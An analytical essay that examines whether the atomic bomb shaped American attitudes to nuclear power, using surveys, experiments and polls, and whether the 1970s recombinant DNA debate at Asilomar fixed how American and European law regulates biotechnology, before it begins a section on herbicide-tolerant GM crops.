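The most detailed study of what this fear consists of came out of a dispute over the federal government's plan to bury its most radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For *What Comes to Mind When You Hear the Words "Nuclear Waste Repository"?* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1990), interviewers telephoned 3,334 people between April 1988 and January 1990, in one national sample and separate samples from Nevada, Southern California and the Phoenix area. They asked for the first thought or image that came to mind on hearing "underground nuclear waste repository", then for the next, up to six. In Phoenix, they said "storage facility" instead of "repository".

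The respondents gave exactly 10,000 answers. The researchers read them and devised categories to fit, 13 broad and 92 narrower. They left 561 answers unsorted.

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Danger, poison, accidents | 16.8% |
| Death and sickness | 7.8% |
| Environmental damage | 6.9% |
| General dislike, such as "bad" or "ugly" | 6.8% |
| Fear | 4.0% |
| War and the end of the world | 1.3% |
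| The military and weapons | 1.1% |
| Anything plainly positive | 1.0% |

"Dangerous" came up 539 times, "death" 306 times and "safe" 37 times. Nevada's nuclear agency commissioned the study while the state was fighting the repository, so it had an interest in finding revulsion. But the national sample gave much the same answers as the Nevadans, and it is hard to see how the agency could have influenced those.

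Few of the answers concern the bomb, the supposed source of the fear. War, weapons and the military together account for 232 answers. Half of those came from Phoenix, perhaps because "storage facility" made people think of an arms depot. Nevadans gave the fewest, 27 out of 2,448, although the government was still testing its weapons in their state. In the war category, five people named Hiroshima and one named Nagasaki. Under danger, 18 named Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979, and seven named Chernobyl. Under environmental damage, seven named Love Canal, the chemical dump in New York State.

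The same research programme asked more than 2,500 people how close they would be willing to live to each of ten facilities. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman) reports a median answer of 200 miles for the waste repository in all three places surveyed. That was twice the distance for a chemical-waste landfill, the next least popular facility, and three to eight times the distances for oil refineries, pesticide factories and nuclear power plants. The median distance for a nuclear power plant was therefore between 25 and 70 miles, in the same range as for a refinery. If the bomb were the main source of dread, I would expect people to fear the reactor, where fission happens, more than buried waste.

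### What the images can show about cause

The images were correlated with political choices. More than 90 percent of Nevadans who rated their first image very negative would have voted against the repository, and more than half of those who rated theirs positive would have voted for it. The images may have driven the votes. It is equally possible that people had already made up their minds, in a state where the governor and legislature were campaigning against the project, and gave a word that matched their view.

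A person who answers "death" may have Hiroshima in mind, or Chernobyl, or a relative with cancer, and the word alone doesn't show which. Slovic and colleagues argue that the bomb shaped the answers because they resemble those other psychologists got when they asked people for their images of nuclear war, which included a lot of death, destruction, pain and contamination. But any lethal poison would bring most of those to mind.

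A 1979 study by Slovic and other colleagues is better evidence. Even before Three Mile Island, people asked to describe a typical reactor accident described something like the aftermath of a nuclear war, so the accident cannot have given them that picture. They could have got it from the press, though, which gave enormous publicity to the earliest official studies of reactor safety. Those studies described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths and an area the size of Pennsylvania laid waste. The 1990 report held that the explanation "undoubtedly" involved Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The later article says that it "likely" did, which fits the evidence better.

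Slovic and colleagues also suggest another way the weapons programme led people to distrust nuclear waste. The Department of Energy, which was to run the nuclear waste repository, also ran the weapons plants, and in the 1980s the news often reported that waste had been leaking at those plants for decades. In the national survey, 68 percent disagreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully. On this account, the weapons makers' behaviour would have given people reason to distrust nuclear waste even if nobody had ever dropped a bomb.

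### Experiments on weapons and energy

Experiments can give better evidence of cause than lists of associations can. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different things and compare their answers, so a difference too large for chance must come from what they read. Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, report two such studies of the American public. The first, on a nationally representative sample of 904, found that attitudes toward civilian and military nuclear technology are related. The second gave a sample of 1,003 persuasive information about nuclear energy or nuclear weapons, and information about each technology changed opinions of the other.

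This is attitude spillover in the strict sense, and it is the best evidence that weapons still affect what Americans think of power plants. Baron and Herzog suggest that attitudes toward weapons may even drive attitudes toward energy. Someone who thinks worse of reactors after reading an alarming passage about warheads has presumably carried the alarm across. But their second study, which they call exploratory, found influence in both directions, as did a later multi-stage experiment in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes* (Baron 2022).

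The experiments also leave it unclear why opinions about energy change. A message about weapons might change someone's view of weapons, which then changes their view of energy. Or it might change something broader, such as trust in government or in scientists, that affects both opinions. Either way, both opinions change after one message. Coppock and Green (2022) worked through the possible causal models for this kind of result and counted 17 that fit it. In only eight does a change in one attitude produce the change in the other. The experiments therefore show that weapons and energy are connected in people's minds, but not that opinions about weapons determine opinions about energy.

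A one-off survey experiment also usually measures opinion minutes after the message, so it shows little about whether the change lasts even a week. Its respondents are present-day Americans, most of whom were born long after 1945, so it cannot show that Hiroshima created the link between nuclear power and weapons. Baron's account of the history gives a reason for doubt, because both supporters and opponents of nuclear power spent decades trying to change how closely the public associated the two. Eisenhower tried to separate them in his 1953 speech, while campaigners against reactors had every reason to connect them. If the link has survived partly because people kept rebuilding it, the bombing made the link possible but did not fix public feeling by itself.

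*Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) describes an experiment by Abdulla and colleagues in which participants chose their ideal mix of energy sources for cutting carbon emissions. One group saw the calculated risk of each source along with its name, and the other saw only the risk. People who knew which source was nuclear used 40 percent less of it. Both groups saw the same risk figures, so the name itself must have put people off, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were reacting to Hiroshima, Chernobyl or nuclear waste.

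### Deadly rays before 1945

The historian Spencer Weart traces the fear back centuries before the bomb. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), he observed that stories about nuclear disaster reuse much older plots. As Crease retells it in *Nuclear fear revisited*, the scientist who pries into nature's secrets with a special machine and releases a power that destroys the world is a modern version of the alchemist or magician in earlier tales. Early in the twentieth century, writers attached these stories to the newly discovered radioactivity, imagining uncanny rays that could bring a hideous death or a miraculous new life, and weapons that could end the world. H. G. Wells had put "atomic bombs" into a novel by 1914.

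The fear is older than the bomb, so the bomb cannot have created it. But the bomb could have confirmed it, as Slovic and colleagues argue using Weart's history. The old stories had a hopeful side as well as a frightening one, and comic books kept both. Spider-Man gained his powers from a radioactive spider, while many villains got theirs from nuclear accidents. Yet hardly any of the 10,000 answers about nuclear waste were hopeful. Slovic and colleagues think fear came to outweigh hope because Hiroshima made the frightening side of the stories real.

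However, hopeful images of civilian nuclear power persisted for at least twenty-five years after Hiroshima. Magazine coverage of it was mostly favourable through the 1950s. The interviews about Yucca Mountain took place after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so those accidents may have helped drive out the good images.

Weart gives weapons a different role. He told Crease that a significant part of the fear of reactors was "displaced fear of nuclear war". If so, the fear should rise and fall with the danger of war rather than persist as a first impression would. Weart thinks it did fall after 1986, when the summit at Reykjavik began to ease the Cold War. He thinks Chernobyl also reduced the fear, because the accident ended the industry's grander promises and helped to stop new construction, which left the anti-nuclear movement with less to fight.

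Polls give this only patchy support. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports a 1999 Associated Press poll in which 45 percent favoured using nuclear energy for electricity, ten points fewer than in 1989. The end of the Cold War had not raised support. Age is a better test, since Weart expects people born after 1986 to have grown up without the old anxiety. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 opposed a nuclear plant in their area, against 59 percent of those aged 55 and over. This fits Weart's expectation, but earlier surveys found either no age gap or slightly more opposition among the young, so I would not rely on it.

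### The puzzle of X-rays

Medical X-rays came half a century before the bomb and were the first use of radiation most people heard of. They can also cause cancer. Yet in the classic 1970s surveys of perceived risk, lay people ranked nuclear power near the top of a list of hazards and X-rays much lower, while experts judged X-rays the more dangerous of the two.

The claim about first uses fits public attitudes poorly, whether one treats the technology as radiation or as fission. If it is radiation, its first prominent use was medical, and the public should have been inclined to accept reactors. If it is fission, its first prominent use was the bomb, but then fear of the bomb's radiation should have extended to medical radiation, and it mostly didn't. Someone defending the claim can choose between the two after seeing how people reacted, which makes the claim hard to prove wrong.

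Other explanations of how people feel about nuclear power don't depend on the bomb. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that people accept far more risk from activities they choose and from those whose benefits they can see. A patient agrees to an X-ray and gets a diagnosis the same day. Someone who lives near a reactor may not have agreed to it, and would get the same electricity from a coal plant. Surveys support the point about benefits. De Kirby and Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, conclude that perceived benefits predict support for it better than perceived risks do. Concern that someone might divert spent fuel to make weapons is among the weaker predictors, according to Innovation News Network, a trade outlet.

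### The polls before and after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power was most popular in the years nearest the bomb, when it should have been least popular if the bomb had fixed opinion. De Kirby and Nordhaus find that 70 to 80 percent of Americans supported nuclear energy in surveys before 1977–78. Most Americans were evidently willing to support reactors, whatever they felt about the bomb. Support for building more plants was lower, with 48 percent in favour and 31 percent against in a 1976 poll reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

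Public opinion turned against nuclear power shortly before Three Mile Island, the accident usually blamed for the shift. In October 1978, five months before the accident, the Harris poll found that 56 percent of respondents opposed a nuclear plant in their community and 35 percent favored one. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* called this a sharp reversal of Harris's earlier results. By the mid to late 1980s, some surveys put overall support for nuclear power below 40 percent.

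The longest continuous series of polls since then shows a recovery in support. In the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026), 77 percent of 1,016 respondents favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity, up from about half in 1983. According to Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's main lobby group, established the research programme in 1983 "to guide stakeholder communications", and other sponsors have joined since. The 2026 report includes advice on winning over the undecided.

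That matters more because independent pollsters get different answers. Gallup has asked the same question since 1994, when an industry group co-sponsored the first of these polls.

| Year | In favour, Gallup | In favour, Bisconti |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | – | about 50% |
| 1994 | 57% | – |
| 2001 | 46% | – |
| 2006 | 56% | – |
| 2010 | 62% | – |
| 2015 | 51% | – |
| 2016 | 44% | – |
| 2022 | – | 77% |
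| 2025 | 61% | 72% |
| 2026 | – | 77% |

Support for nuclear energy has risen and fallen in Gallup's polls. In 2016 they showed a majority against it for the first time (Common Dreams, 2016). By 2025 support was back to within a point of its record, according to *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy Nears Record High* (2025). Bisconti's figure that year was 11 points higher than Gallup's. Some of the gap may come from method, since Gallup interviews by telephone and records people with no opinion, whereas Bisconti uses an online panel and reports support and opposition that add up to 100 percent.

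The industry series also exaggerates the long-term rise in support because it starts in 1983, when opinion was still low after Three Mile Island. Much of the rise since then has only brought support back to its level in the early 1970s. Both series do show support rising over the past decade, and Pew Research Center (2026) also found a small increase since 2022 in support for more nuclear power.

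Swings of this size over a few years suggest that people's impressions of nuclear power are not fixed. De Kirby and Nordhaus doubt that most people have much of an opinion on it at all. In one survey, nearly 20 percent of those who said they opposed nuclear energy also wanted the country to rely on it more. Support also jumps when the question mentions electricity, perhaps because the word makes people less likely to think of weapons. Over the long run, support rises and falls with worry about energy supplies. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44 percent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 percent of everyone else.

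### The same bomb in other countries

People everywhere learned of Hiroshima, but their reactions to Three Mile Island differed by country. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* compared polls from before and after the accident. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and hardly changed in Japan and West Germany. In France it seems to have fallen, even though 76 percent of the French thought the accident serious or worse and only 13 percent believed that one could not happen in France. The polls used different wording and intervals, so only the rough picture is reliable.

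Opinion in Japan, the natural place to look for a lasting effect of the bomb, changed little after the accident. South Korea is also hard to reconcile with Weart's idea that people displaced their fear of the bomb onto nuclear power. It was the most favourable to nuclear power of 18 countries surveyed in 2005, the year North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons. The United States came second.

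### What has persisted

Hostility to nuclear power has faded in the United States, but the sense that it is dangerous has lasted. In 2026, only 5 percent of Bisconti's respondents strongly opposed it, but "dangerous" stood out in opponents' explanations, as it had in answers about nuclear waste in 1990. Their main reasons were safety, waste, accidents and radiation, not weapons. Reassuring people about safety may remind them of the danger. In 2025, a single graph showing how reliably American reactors run raised strong support from 29 to 44 percent. A year later, eight messages, half of them about safety, raised it only from 30 to 33 percent, and Bisconti suspects that the talk of safety partly explains the smaller increase.

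People also underestimate their neighbours' support for nuclear energy. Although 77 percent favoured it, only 58 percent thought most people in their community did.

Opposition to having a nuclear plant nearby has weakened less than opposition to nuclear power in general. In Gallup (2026), 53 percent of Americans opposed building a plant in their area and 45 percent were in favour, compared with 63 and 34 percent in 2001. Nearly two-thirds of the 2026 opponents were strongly opposed. In Bisconti's survey, 70 percent would accept a small reactor beside the existing plant nearest to them, but for many Americans that plant is far away, so they were in effect accepting a reactor in someone else's area.

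Local opposition to nuclear plants is probably not due to the bomb, since people also oppose large industrial sites with no such history. According to Gallup, seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and nearly half of all Americans strongly oppose one. A nuclear plant is now less unpopular with its neighbours than some other large industrial sites.

The connection that Baron and Herzog found is the only evidence that still points clearly to the bomb, and most people don't seem to think about that connection until something reminds them of it. Between 1973 and 2015, pollsters asked the most questions about nuclear energy after the attacks of September 2001, when Americans feared that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons, rather than after an accident. A new nuclear scare could revive the association, and the experiments give some reason to think that this would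 reduce support for reactors.

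## Did the laboratory debate of the 1970s fix which biotechnology risks the law looks for?

In 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, learned that researchers at Stanford planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Over the next five years, biologists tried to agree on safety rules before anything had gone wrong.

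The laboratory debate of the 1970s was about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The technique had no practical application yet, and it became famous as a laboratory hazard. To some extent, regulators went on looking mainly for laboratory accidents, as they would have if that reputation had fixed the law. But the same debate also influenced two legal systems with opposite criteria for what triggers regulation.

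### From one experiment to national guidelines

Paul Berg, who led the Stanford group, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A graduate student, Janet Mertz, planned to join SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and let the bacterium *Escherichia coli* copy them. Pollack telephoned Berg to object that bacteria with cancer genes might colonise people. Several million people had already received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. Berg shelved the experiment that autumn. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that scientists reviewed the vaccine evidence in January 1973 and found no sign that cancer rates had changed.

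By then, joining DNA had become easy. Mertz and a colleague had found that one enzyme leaves cut DNA with ends that stick together, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. That summer John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Boyer and Cohen to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Morrow had picked a frog gene because it seemed unlikely to worry anyone. But their success suggested that bacteria could copy genes from any species, including dangerous ones, and it helped bring about a moratorium.

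In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, all scientists observed the moratorium. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, identifies its closest precedent as a 1940 agreement among physicists to withhold results that might help the Axis powers build a bomb.

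The committee wanted time for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The 153 participants were 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. On the third evening the lawyers explained who might sue the scientists and which officials might take over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted to resume most of the work under safeguards, with four or five voting against.

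A day later, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. NIH released full guidelines for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors on 23 June 1976 (NIH 1976). Fredrickson was NIH director at the time, so his history is partly an account of his own decisions.

### Why containment suited the worry

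The guidelines relied on containment, meaning keeping an organism inside the laboratory or making sure it cannot live outside. Physical containment uses equipment and procedures, such as safety cabinets and air locks. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria, plasmids and viruses that can multiply only under laboratory conditions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the strictness of both to the estimated risk of each experiment.

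| Level | Main precautions | Examples of work at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | Also no pipetting by mouth and restricted access | Genes from frogs and other cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Also gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened bacteria | Genes from mammals and birds, DNA from animal viruses |
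| High | Also air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | The most dangerous work with disease-causing bacteria |
| Deferred | No existing laboratory was good enough | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products |

The scale reflects the tumour-virus experiment that began the debate. Scientists suspected that the DNA of warm-blooded animals contained dormant viruses, some of which might cause cancer in people, so work with a mouse gene required stricter containment than work with a frog gene. The conference's panel on viruses also took its grades of risk from the National Cancer Institute, which already used them for work on tumour viruses.

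Physical and biological barriers are much stronger together than either is alone. If one culture in a thousand leaked and one leaked culture in a million survived outside, only one culture in a billion would both leak and survive, assuming the two chances were independent. Grading the experiments also made agreement easier. Berg recalled that it "turned the debate around", because the scientists no longer had to choose between allowing all the research and banning all of it.

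Escape was a real danger. In 1973 smallpox infected a technician at a London laboratory and spread to people outside, killing two. But containment does little to prevent deliberate harm, since a weapons maker can start with a hardy strain and take it out of the laboratory. It also doesn't suit agriculture, where an engineered bacterium is useless unless it can live in a field.

### What the organisers left out

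Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar conference by excluding military use from discussion, as well as the genetic engineering of humans, where ethics and politics might obscure the technical questions.

Many scientists thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for years. Still, it is hard to see how a conference of biologists could have stopped a secret state programme. Grace also reports Baltimore's later view that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons than artificial ones. If he was right, omitting weapons may have done little harm in the early decades.

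The organisers passed up chances to hear about ethics. They considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who proposed to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the direction of research. Jonathan Beckwith, a geneticist active in the radical group Science for the People, could not come, and the organisers turned down the younger colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists. Science for the People sent an open letter calling for public participation, which participants received on the third day but never formally discussed.

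Mertz's story suggests that the narrow agenda was a choice. Yi found that Mertz had taken a course from Signer on the medical, eugenic and military uses of genetics, and had not seriously considered the cancer risk until Pollack raised it. Mertz came to the project with broader worries than the concern about cancer that stopped it.

Commercial interests were already involved. Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, in the names of Cohen and Boyer. Berg knew about the application, but most researchers in the field did not. When Robert Helling, a co-author of the original work, asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

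Berg and colleagues discussed industry, medicine and agriculture in only one sentence, which warned that large-scale use might cause serious problems. They counted ecological disruption as a harm, but mainly as something an escaped organism might cause. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of ecologists. NIH banned the deliberate release of engineered organisms in its guidelines, so nobody yet had to work out how to judge a release.

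Some critics thought the arrangement too narrow, and others thought it too restrictive. At a National Academy forum in 1977, protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin chanted "we will not be cloned", and a coalition of environmentalists and scientists objected that the guidelines did not cover privately funded work. Historians such as Sheldon Krimsky and Charles Weiner have since faulted the organisers for considering only technical risk. The biologist James Watson wanted the moratorium to end without the proposed restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the panels' advice would end up "crystallizing into legislation".

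The critics are right that a small group of scientists set the agenda, but it is harder to show that leaving a subject out in 1975 kept it out of regulation. By February 1990, the NIH committee that had begun with work on bacteria was considering an experiment to put a marker gene into cancer patients. That was a modest form of human genetic modification, the subject Baltimore had set aside.

### Insulin and the relaxation of the rules

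Recombinant DNA had a hopeful image before the moratorium. In May 1974, two months before Berg's committee published its appeal, the *New York Times* described bacteria that might one day make large supplies of insulin for diabetics. At the time, drug makers extracted insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs.

The safety rules influenced how the first such insulin was made. Copying the natural human gene required a laboratory at the highest level of physical containment, and few existed. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, avoided this requirement by having chemists build the gene from scratch. The strictest rules covered unknown fragments of natural DNA, which might contain a hidden virus, whereas a synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put in it.

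A rival group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in early 1977 by using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The group eventually destroyed the bacteria. An observer in Boyer's university laboratory around that time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1982 under the same law as other medicines, so the first widely known product of recombinant DNA did not need a new statute.

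By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines. Specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium would usually fail to make the protein from a natural animal gene. The NIH began to ease the rules at the end of 1978, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. Yi attributes the easing partly to commercial pressure, though the scientific reasons were strong enough to explain the first changes.

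The NIH guidelines were close to the opposite of locked in. Berg and colleagues had recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved. The NIH could revise the guidelines without an act of Congress, the scientists who had helped write them wanted them loosened, and hardly anyone had a financial interest in keeping them strict.

### Opposite triggers in America and Europe

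Even after they were relaxed, the guidelines still applied only to work that used recombinant DNA. They did not cover research on a dangerous natural virus, but a laboratory moving a harmless gene between harmless bacteria might have to register the experiment. This criterion made sense when the question was what to do about a new technique. Fredrickson notes that the guidelines still used their original definition of recombinant DNA in 1990.

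The ban on release became a problem once companies and universities wanted to test organisms outdoors. The NIH gradually allowed exceptions, and in 1983 it approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Rifkin's organisation sued, and in 1984 a federal judge halted the test because the NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects.

In 1986 the White House's Coordinated Framework left the regulation of biotechnology to existing agencies under existing laws. The FDA would judge foods and medicines, the Department of Agriculture possible plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and certain microbes. Officials were supposed to consider what a product was and how people would use it, regardless of the technique that had produced it. But by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend meetings of the committee that coordinated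 the agencies until it was reformed.

The European Community, later the European Union (EU), took the opposite approach in 1990 with two directives, which member states had to put into national law. One covered the contained use of genetically modified microbes, and the other the deliberate release of modified organisms. The release directive defined a modified organism as one whose genes had changed in a way that does not occur through natural mating or recombination, and listed the techniques that counted. Anyone who wanted to release or sell such an organism needed consent first, even if a conventionally bred organism with the same trait would not have needed it.

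| Rules | Main trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Use of recombinant DNA in research that the NIH reaches through its funding | The NIH and a committee at each institution |
| American Coordinated Framework, 1986 | The product and its intended use | Existing federal agencies |
| European directives, 1990 | Use of listed techniques to alter genes | National authorities, with a say for other member states |

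The European rules kept more of the Asilomar approach. One law covered work inside the laboratory and another covered releases outside it. The release directive treated a release as a gradual loosening of containment, with each step depending on the results of the one before.

Scientists from Britain, France, West Germany and several other European countries had attended Asilomar, so a lack of contact with the American debate cannot explain the difference. Europe's legal situation probably explains more. Denmark had passed a law on gene technology in 1986. In 1989 a court in the German state of Hesse blocked a Hoechst plant for making insulin with engineered bacteria, because no statute authorised the technology. Common rules would stop differing national laws from dividing the European market. The United States already had national agencies with broad powers, and one of them had approved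 insulin made this way without difficulty.

The American system was also less purely product-based than its founders suggested. The Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency still chose which plants and microbes to examine based partly on whether they were engineered, which later mattered for crops.

### The revision fifty years later

In February 2025 scientists, historians and others met near Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. They produced 27 appeals, called entreaties, each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the subjects included two that the first conference had excluded or barely touched, biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms. American farmers now use engineered nitrogen-fixing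 bacteria on millions of acres.

Some new proposals still copied the old method. Participants discussed environmental safety levels for released organisms, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. One appeal proposed similar levels of access to AI systems trained on biological data. Participants also heard that controlling such systems may be harder than containing bacteria. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and writes genetic sequences, left human viruses out of its training data, but within a month of publication a user had added viral data and posted the result online.

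The NIH began work on replacing the guidelines in September 2025 and published a draft in August 2026. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the rules would cover laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves natural disease-causing microbes, toxins, or genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants. The definition of modification would include changes made with chemicals or radiation, so joining DNA would lose its special status. The draft is closer to a product-based rule because it starts from the possible harm to people.

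The draft would also narrow the policy's scope by dropping modified plants, as well as plant pathogens that do not cause human disease, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). Deliberate release would stay outside the policy and be left to other agencies. The NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December.

A separate federal policy covers gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Here too, the danger of the result triggers the restrictions. In July 2026 the NIH's director announced the first explicit ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The ban was due to take effect in mid-November, and Infection Control Today's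 *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it will weaken preparation for outbreaks.

### Did the first impression last?

The timing indicates that the laboratory debate had a real but limited influence on which risks the law looks for. Worry about tumour viruses came before recombinant DNA and clearly shaped the 1975 scale of risks, which is why the scale ranked mammal genes as riskier than frog genes. But that part of the scale began to disappear within four years. Newspapers had also described the medical benefits before the moratorium, so the order in which people heard about benefits and hazards cannot explain why the first rules concentrated on hazards.

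Comparing countries gives stronger evidence against the thesis. The same debate preceded a product-based framework in the United States and a process-based one in Europe, so it cannot have determined what triggers regulation. Treating insulin, the first product most people heard of, as the flagship use does not solve this problem. It fits the American outcome, but a German court blocked an insulin plant until the country had a law on gene technology. Laboratory rules on the two continents were more alike, but the debate may not be the reason, since governments could have copied one another or faced the same microbes.

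Some of the early rules changed sooner than others. The NIH quickly relaxed its containment levels, but its laboratory guidelines kept recombinant DNA as the trigger for oversight for about fifty years. There is little sign that anyone tried to replace that trigger earlier and failed, so it may have lasted because researchers found it tolerable.

The limited reach of the American rules has proved harder to change. The NIH's guidelines bound only the scientists it funded and their institutions, so a company with private money could ignore them. In the late 1970s members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research by law, but none passed. Cohen and other scientists, who stood to lose control over their own work, campaigned against them. The same gap remains in newer policies. The gain-of-function ban applies only to federal support, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers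 federal grantees* calls on Congress to extend a new system for checking orders of synthetic DNA beyond federally funded science. This lasting gap is the best evidence of lock-in in the American case, and it owes more to which institution took charge in 1975 than to what the public feared.

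## Did herbicide-tolerant crops decide how genetically modified food is judged and regulated?

Supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops often blame Europe's hostility to them on bad luck. On this account, the first GM food Europeans encountered was soybeans that a pesticide company had altered to survive its own weedkiller. Europeans saw risks to themselves and profits for the company, and have judged every later GM crop by those soybeans. If a more nutritious food had come first, Europe might have accepted the technology.

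The claim that herbicide-tolerant crops decided how genetically modified food is judged and regulated is partly right about attitudes and mostly wrong about the origin of the law. But in June 2026, thirty years after the first herbicide-tolerant soybeans arrived, the European Union (EU) relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants and explicitly excluded herbicide-tolerant ones from the change.

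### The first products

The first GM food on sale was the Flavr Savr, a tomato that the Californian company Calgene had altered to soften more slowly. It reached American shops in 1994. Calgene had put the trait into an inferior variety, which disappointed both shoppers and farmers, according to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (Quemada, 2022), a review for people who hope to release engineered mosquitoes against malaria.

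Britain's first GM food was also a tomato product. In 1996 the British company Zeneca launched a canned purée that cost less than the ordinary kind and was labelled as made from genetically engineered tomatoes. Sainsbury and Safeway stocked it, but Tesco refused. Shoppers bought 1.8 million cans before it disappeared a few years later.

Field crops became the flagship use of genetic modification, rather than either tomato. From 1996, farmers planted soybeans and oilseed rape that tolerate a weedkiller, and maize and cotton that make an insect-killing protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). By 2014, GM crops covered 181.5 million hectares, about 13 percent of the world's arable land, and 82 percent of all soybeans were GM, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015). Lucht works for the Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical industry's association.

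Most herbicide-tolerant crops survive glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to make some building blocks of their proteins. It kills almost any green plant, so farmers growing ordinary soybeans had to use it before the crop came up. Monsanto found a bacterium with a version of the enzyme that glyphosate cannot block, and moved the gene for it into soybeans. Farmers could then spray a whole field mid-season and kill the weeds but not the crop. Another company did the same with a second weedkiller, glufosinate.

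### Who gained

Farmers adopted herbicide-tolerant crops quickly. American sugar-beet growers had only a little GM seed in 2006 and 2007, but by 2009 GM beet made up 95 percent of their crop. Herbicide-tolerant crops did not consistently raise yields, but they made weeding cheaper and more flexible, and the time saved let some farming families take paid work elsewhere. They also made it easier to control weeds without ploughing, which protects the soil. Farmers applied more weedkiller overall, though Quemada cites estimates that glyphosate did less environmental damage than the chemicals it replaced.

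Shoppers gained too, but had no way to see it. Lucht cites an estimate that, without GM crops, world prices would be 9.6 percent higher for soybeans and 5.8 percent higher for maize. Soybeans and maize are a small part of the price of most foods, so the saving on any one item is tiny. Animals eat 70 to 90 percent of the GM harvest, and most of the rest goes into processed food as oil, starch or flour. A European shopper in 1997 could see only that the company selling both the seed and the spray had changed the food.

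### The backlash in Europe and its effects in Africa

The first American shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996, and environmental groups protested intensely. Traders had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, so buyers could not easily avoid them. Activists made Monsanto their main target, although it was not the largest company in the field. Opponents could present a weedkiller-tolerant crop as a way to sell more weedkiller, and Monsanto's ban on farmers saving its seed as a bid to control the food supply.

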